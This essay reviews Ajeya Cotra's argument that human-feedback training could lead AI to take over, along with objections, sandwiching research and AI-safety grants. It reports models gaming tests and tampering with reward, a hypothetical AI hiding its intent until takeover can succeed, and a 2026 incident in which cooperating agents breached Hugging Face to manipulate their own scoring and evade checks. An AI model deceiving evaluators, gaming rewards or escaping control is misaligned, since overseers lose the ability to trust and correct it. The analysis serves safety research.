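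In the laboratory, Alex got more reward by appearing to behave well, because people controlled the rewards and could catch most misconduct. If Alex's goal is reward, it will eventually get more by seizing the computers that record the rewards. People would never give it the maximum every time, because the training works only if better results earn more. If Alex has some other goal, human control is still an obstacle, since people can retrain or replace it.

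Cotra thought Alex might also want to help people, but she saw no particular reason to expect it. A helpful Alex would still have to play the training game to keep its reward high, so it would behave the same in the laboratory as a model with quite different goals.

Magma might catch an early attempt by Alex to seize control and punish it with a large negative reward. As with the rechecked answers, this discourages only attempts that Magma can discover in time to punish, and nobody can punish a takeover that succeeds. The punishment may therefore teach Alex to wait until it is confident of winning, in which case Magma would see fewer warning signs while the danger stayed the same. Punishment might instead remove Alex's inclination to seize control, but Alex would behave the same way in either case for as long as people remained in control.

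Cotra applied similar reasoning to other ordinary remedies, such as more thoughtful evaluators, more varied training and staged temptations to misbehave. They would all improve everyday behaviour, and she expected them to fix most safety problems unrelated to takeover. But they change which actions earn reward without making Alex stop pursuing reward.

The countermeasures she left open don't take good behaviour at face value:

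- Researchers could learn to read a model's motives from its internal workings.
- They could stage convincing opportunities for takeover and reject models that take them.
- Companies could tighten security around the computers that record rewards, and train several different models to check one another.
- They could also stop at models too weak to take control, and use those models' help to solve the rest of the problem.
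- Evaluators could learn to resist manipulation and reward honest methods over good results. Sandwiching, in which non-experts practise supervising a model more capable than they are, is one way to study such supervision.

Cotra argued that companies would need measures like these to avoid takeover, though she did not think avoiding it was necessarily hard. She also argued that a company could care a great deal about safety in general and still not take these measures.

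### Does training produce a model that wants reward?

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, and that people misunderstand this. Suppose somebody presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's processing is about rubbish, so training strengthens rubbish-collecting. If the robot later learns that the button exists, nothing in its training has made it care about the button. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

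Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for high reward must produce a model that wants reward. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but that isn't what most people want.

Cotra's essay makes the same comparison with evolution and allows that a model might pursue something other than reward. Turner's objection therefore weakens only one of the two routes to takeover in the last step, though it raises a problem for the other. If training builds separate habits for separate situations, Alex may have no goal broad enough to make taking over the world worthwhile. Cotra wrote in the appendices that a strong argument that a model would carry over habits rather than goals could change her mind.

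Turner has since given up part of his case. In a later essay, he explained that he had expected a system to form other motives before it learned what reward was. But language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Cotra had made this point in her appendices. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. His test for reward-seeking is whether a model reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

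### Could HFDT produce such a model?

The argument depends on HFDT producing a model as capable as Alex, and Cotra said she would not defend this assumption. The model might have to be too large to afford, people might be unable to create enough difficult and varied tasks, or the training might fail for technical reasons. Transformative AI might also come from many small models with specialised jobs. In any of these cases, the argument would not apply to the method that succeeded, although that method could have its own dangers.

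The objection has become weaker since 2022. Developers still train a network to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the resulting models already speed up AI research a great deal. But speeding up researchers is easier than replacing them, so the assumption remains unproven.

### Shah's case that catastrophe is not the default

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, answered Cotra's argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. He agreed that inaccurate feedback could easily teach models to deceive, and said this might even be likely. But he doubted that it would teach them to seek power over the world. He said that developers will train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so models would naturally learn to cheat whenever this raises their score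 by the end of the task. A takeover would make sense only for a model with much longer-term ambitions.

Shah called it plausible that a habit of deception learned on short tasks would extend to long ones. He thought this was worth a lot of effort to prevent, but he saw no argument that it should be expected. He also thought researchers would encounter many of the underlying problems early enough to work on them.

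This objection identifies a real gap. Cotra explains why a model would deceive its evaluators, but she gives less reason to think it would care about anything after the task ends. The gap is narrower if, as Cotra points out, Magma retroactively changes rewards when it discovers misconduct. Only the final reward then counts, so a model that wants a high score on a week-long task has a reason to care about what people find out months later. How much this matters depends on how often developers revise rewards retroactively.

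Wheaton goes much further than Shah and, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the chance that transformative AI will be deceptively aligned by default below 1 percent. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Even if Wheaton is right, a model could still cheat for a higher score without any such plan.

### How recent models behave

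In 2022 Cotra said that few realistic experiments could change her mind, because models at the time were not capable enough to play the training game. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to learn whether humans would conquer them. The question has become easier to study as models have grown more capable, and their behaviour partly fits the argument.

Recent models often cheat. Turner gives the example of a model that is supposed to write a program but instead hard-codes the answers the tests expect. He distinguishes this from trying to increase the reward for its own sake, which he says researchers have hardly seen. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers gradually nudged a model towards modifying its own reward function, and by Turner's count it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

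That result is evidence against models being obsessed with the reward signal. It is weaker evidence against models playing the training game, which they could do without tampering and for many different reasons. Turner himself points out that different motives can produce identical behaviour. Even when a model writes "to get higher reward" in its reasoning, the phrase may just refer to doing the task well.

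Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* falls between the two positions. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control. The essay argues that current models mostly try to look as if they have succeeded at a task. It attributes this behaviour to a jumble of motives that worked well in training, and says the models have no coherent hostile goal and don't intend sabotage. It still says the problem could end in catastrophe if nobody solves it.

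This supports Cotra's fifth step, since apparent success differs from real success only where evaluation is imperfect. It supports a weaker form of the sixth step, because the models needn't be deliberately working out how to maximise reward. Shah is also cautious about the more dramatic examples of scheming. In some, he said, the model seems to be playing an evil AI from science fiction, and in others it is defending a value its developers wanted it to have.

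### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Agents are AI models that carry out tasks by operating a computer.) OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking ability. It had meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 began to cooperate, and MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison.

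*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what Cotra and two other outside investigators learned during six days at OpenAI. They used AI to help analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. According to MINT Research, the AI repeatedly left out evidence and was overconfident, and some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller data. The scale of the incident is therefore better established than the agents' motives.

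Cotra explained the causes on Patel's podcast, where she spoke as one of the METR investigators. About 30 to 40 percent of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents' training had taught them to persist even when a task looked impossible. Within four hours the agents found a way to cheat that would have worked. But they expected a further check on how they had reached their answers, so they spent the next five days trying to get around it, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

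The agents' main aim was to influence how their tasks were scored. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026), Cotra wrote that most of the agents attacking the company were looking for information about the scoring, whereas she had assumed they wanted to steal answers. She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Many of them believed they would fail anyway, which makes this weaker evidence of loyalty to the group. One agent that had started a series of such experiments withdrew from a later one when it judged the risk to its own result too high.

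Cotra compared the attack with the cheating known six months earlier, which typically involved one agent altering a test or finding an answer file. Against that background, she felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant a takeover that begins inside an AI company, with agents that keep themselves running there without permission and gradually gain control of the company's work and its future models. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, which is a much weaker claim than that a takeover would happen by then. (In January she had put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control during 2026 at 0.5 percent.)

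The 50 percent is Cotra's impression of how far the incident had gone, not a probability. She was judging how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how deceptive they were. Nobody has a scale for combining these, and the remaining half may be harder than the first. Her more specific point is easier to assess. The agents were not trying hard to fool human investigators, and if future agents try harder, the next incident may be much less visible.

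The attack strongly supports the fourth step of the 2022 argument, because the agents studied how OpenAI would judge them and carried out plans over several days. It also fits Cotra's claim that safety checks change how models game their training but don't stop them from doing it. The agents went from simple cheating to a large effort to deceive because they expected a check. The attack supports the fifth step only indirectly, since the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person.

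The last two steps remain unresolved. OpenAI could still stop its agents, and Cotra does not include a drive for lasting control among their aims. Shah had predicted that models would cheat to get a high score by the end of a task, and they largely did. The agents' joint projects did outlast many individual agents, so cooperation can extend a short-term aim over a longer period. But five days is within the week or month Shah had in mind.

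One reader of Cotra's post doubted that "rogue" was the right word for the agents, because they may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, using cooperation and concealment as means. Astral Codex Ten quoted a similar description of the incident as a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. "Rogue" is a fair description of agents that broke into another company's systems against their developer's wishes, but it suggests a desire for independence that nobody has shown they had. Cotra's argument doesn't require that desire, because a model that pursues only a high score would still have a reason to take control if that could secure the score permanently.

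## Supervising models that know more than their overseers, and the grants

The takeover argument assumes that evaluators can't always tell good work from work that only looks good. In March 2021, more than a year before she made that argument, Cotra proposed that researchers study this problem by practising on existing models that know more about some subject than the people training them.

### Getting health advice out of GPT-3

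Her example was health advice. GPT-3's training data included a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so it tended to write what a random internet user might have written next. She wanted to know how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had succeeded.

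DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, was superhuman in a much stronger sense, since even top Go players might not recognise some of its moves as good. Cotra still rejected such systems as test cases because a computer can work out who won a game of Go, and training on that result is enough to bring out the system's full ability without anyone judging the moves. Health advice has no such score, so training has to rely on human judgement, which becomes unreliable when the model knows more than the judges.

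Cotra wanted researchers to start with an existing large model and not make it bigger, because a larger model might give better advice even if nobody had learned how to supervise it. The closest existing work was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. But the people rating them could judge a summary by reading the post, so the project did not address the difficulty that interested Cotra most.

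### How sandwiching works

Her main suggestion for going further was sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than a group of non-experts but not as well as a group of experts.
2. The experts train one version of the model with demonstrations and feedback, which shows how well it can perform under good supervision.
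3. The non-experts try to train a version that performs equally well. They can use AI tools that explain technical terms or summarise papers, divide the problem among many people, and ask the model to explain itself more simply. They get no help or data from the experts.
4. The researchers compare the results, using the experts' judgement as the standard. The method succeeds if the non-experts match the experts.

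For instance, people who can't program might train a model to write code, or people who speak only English might use a dictionary to train one to translate into French. Without the experts' version, a poor result could simply mean that the model lacked the ability.

Cotra also wanted methods that work across many subjects and don't require much more human effort when the model is 10 or 100 times larger. A method that helps non-programmers check code but doesn't help people check health advice would be a poor guide to supervising a model that is better than everyone at everything. No expert could check that model's answers, so she wanted researchers to practise while there were still experts who could.

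### Objections to the proposal

Yudkowsky's comments on a draft were more favourable than Cotra had expected. His main concern was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking. He wanted researchers to find the medical knowledge inside the model and make the model use it, and he doubted that training the model from the outside was the most promising approach. He thought sandwiching was a useful test, because people who are hard to fool can check whether a model has fooled people who are easier to fool. But he warned that a method might work on a weak model and fail on one that understands human psychology in detail, or fail when developers optimise much harder.

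Cotra revised the draft to welcome other approaches. She was less enthusiastic about examining a network's internals, because she doubted this would scale to models whose concepts people don't understand. She also accepted that her projects were not designed to catch a model that behaves well only until it can safely stop. She hoped milder versions of this behaviour would appear first and researchers could study them.

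Evan Hubinger, who then worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that researchers would spend most of their time on product engineering. He thought getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of work specific to medicine, and he preferred to work directly on making models truthful. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had chosen a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the product work. She thought asking researchers to work on honesty would lead them to fix errors they could already see. Hubinger was persuaded by this point, though he still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

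A reader of the published proposal made the more basic objection that if human feedback alone decides whether a project has succeeded, training will favour answers that look good to people, and the worst failures may produce the most impressive demonstrations. The reader said this didn't apply to sandwiching, where the experts provide a separate check, but gave an 80 percent chance that nobody could solve sandwiching across many subjects without a major conceptual advance. Businesses have faced a similar problem for centuries without solving it, as when an owner who knows no law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants.

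Cotra answered that few people had worked on the AI version, so nobody knew how hard it was, and that failed attempts might lead to the missing idea. The comparison with contracts is also weaker than it looks, because Cotra's plan includes equivalents of retraining the lawyer and hiring a thousand assistants for an afternoon, neither of which a business owner can do. Another reader pointed out that moral questions are harder to fit into the plan, because moral experts disagree and there may be no agreed answer to check against.

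When a reader asked in 2022 whether the takeover argument had changed her mind, Cotra said she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching. She thought safety measures more careful than that argument assumed, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge, could make a significant difference, and that researchers could use sandwiching to test these measures.

### What experiments have found

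Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Non-experts answered multiple-choice questions from a benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and questions about long stories they had too little time to read carefully. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong. With its help they did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without it, though still worse than experts. The result was encouraging but covers only part of Cotra's plan, because the participants did not train the model on their improved answers and the model had no reason to mislead them.

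In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games in which a supervisor tries to catch or resist deception by an opponent. They fitted curves showing how the results depend on each side's general ability, then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 rating points above the trusted one. In chess, that gap gives the stronger player about 91 percent of the points. The calculation allows for intermediate models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one.

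| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap widens. These games are very different from supervising real research, where a supervisor might have better tools or more time. Still, the spread between the games suggests that a method that works for one kind of task may do badly on another, so Cotra's demand for methods that work across subjects is hard to meet.

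### The grants

Cotra's 2021 proposal came with no funding. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was unsure whether to prioritise such work and was not seeking applications. The largest programme she later ran there aimed instead to measure what AI agents can do.

She had joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 but, as she told 80,000 Hours, made no grants until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's foundation had promised money to hundreds of people, and Cotra made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks. She took over the technical AI safety programme in late 2023, after everyone who had worked on it had left. She was already recruiting for the team that October, in a post called *New roles on my team*. She began a four-month sabbatical in September 2024.

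In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) invited researchers to build benchmarks for AI agents and, separately, to study the effects of language models in other ways. Experts disagreed about whether agents would soon outperform people at almost every job, and existing tests couldn't settle the disagreement because most consisted only of self-contained questions for a chatbot. Open Philanthropy had three main criteria for the new benchmarks: success on a test should correspond to success in real work, the hardest tasks should have serious consequences, and scores should rise gradually as agents improve. The hardest tasks should also take a human expert at least a few hours.

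The benchmark programme closed in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. One grant paid for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that is now part of many standard evaluations. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark, and Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* (2025) records a later award of $265,000 from the same programme. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks. Coefficient Giving lists another $2 million for the companion programme. Some of that money paid for a panel of experts who regularly make forecasts about AI.

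*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that at least two of the recipients were professors who also develop agents, so the money may have advanced the technology it was meant to measure. Open Philanthropy had considered this risk and decided that the benefits were greater. It refused to fund projects whose main purpose was to design better agents, but accepted that building a benchmark might improve them incidentally. That rule limits what the grants pay for directly, but any developer can still use a demanding public benchmark as a target.

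Open Philanthropy named METR's tasks as an example of what it wanted, and disclosed that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began.

Cotra was pleased with the benchmark grants but acknowledged the case against her approach. She spent a long time trying to understand in detail why each line of research would reduce the risk of takeover, and if she had not, she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas. She also told applicants that their tasks were probably too easy, even if they thought otherwise. Events have supported that advice, since by early 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models properly.

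### Did long timelines mislead Open Philanthropy?

Yudkowsky has also argued that a belief in long timelines misled Open Philanthropy. The charge is plausible, since shorter timelines would have justified spending more on AI risk. But Cotra's 2020 estimate for 2036 was already above the threshold Open Philanthropy cared about.

It is less clear that the forecast determined which projects received money. Cotra recalled that most technical safety grants between 2015 and 2022 depended on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* says that the organisation funded many people who disagreed about the risks and considered this an advantage. Neither point shows that the total budget was right, since a funder that expected transformative AI by 2030 might have chosen similar people and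 given them far more money.

Even then, money might not have been the main limit. In his comments on the 2021 draft, Yudkowsky said he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on the work of Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, and that he regularly asked Olah whether he had all the resources he could use. If a field can't absorb more money, a shorter timeline is useful mainly as a reason for a funder to start training people earlier.

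### Crunch time

By February 2026 Cotra expected AI to do much of the supervising itself. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a period that she calls crunch time, which starts when AI has automated all or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company and lasts until AI becomes too powerful to control. She thought it might last about 12 months by default, though it could be six months or two years. Progress that would otherwise take a decade or more could happen in that time. (The roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November falls well short of this starting point.)

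Her plan is to move as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it. The first task is alignment research, so that each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. AI could also find and repair security flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers exploit them. It could speed up the detection of new diseases and the production of vaccines and protective equipment. Cotra also hoped it could help people reason and negotiate better, for instance by finding an agreement that both the United States and China would accept.

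Cotra thought people should start building factories, stockpiles and political support for a treaty now, because each takes years. She also favoured stretching the whole transition over 10 or 20 years, with slow, continuous progress rather than a long pause followed by a sudden jump. She thought the plan would give people something useful to do with the extra time.

By the same reasoning, a funder might do more good during crunch time by buying AI labour, perhaps with billions of dollars, than by paying salaries, which took up more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money. But the leading company might refuse to sell access to its best models, or the price might become too high. Cotra suggested holding computer chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia, both of which would gain value if computation became scarce. A grant-maker used to two to four layers of approval would also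 have to decide much faster.

The plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to help but not yet beyond control. There would be no such period if AI went from useful to superintelligent within days, or if it became brilliant at AI research while remaining poor at everything else. Cotra thought the plan was most likely to fail because competition would push companies to use AI's labour to get ahead instead of for safety. Companies say that AI will help make later AI safe, but they have not said how much of its labour they will devote to this. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety. A law could require a larger share, but regulators would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counts as safety research.

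Even a company that assigned half its AI labour to safety would need to know whether the work was any good. People can check everything, but that limits the pace. If checking a piece of research takes a person a tenth as long as doing it, a team that checks everything can produce at most ten times as much as before, however many AI systems it runs. If the team stops checking, it is trusting systems that may want the work to fail. Cotra pointed out that this problem extends beyond alignment research, since an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would also have a reason to do poor work on vaccines.

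She was fairly optimistic that researchers could get useful work out of early systems they didn't fully trust, by restricting what the systems can do and monitoring them closely. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that such control becomes infeasible once AI is capable enough. People would then have to let AI do almost all the safety work and make the strategic decisions. For this to go well, the AI must not be scheming against them and must be good at the work that matters most, including aligning its successors. Redwood therefore recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

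Someone still has to verify that those conditions hold, and by then the AI may know more than anyone who could check. Cotra considered the possibility that misaligned systems might help with further AI research while deliberately doing poor work on safety. She hoped that companies would have to disclose this and that the news would persuade governments to slow AI development. But people would then have to solve the remaining problems without AI's help.
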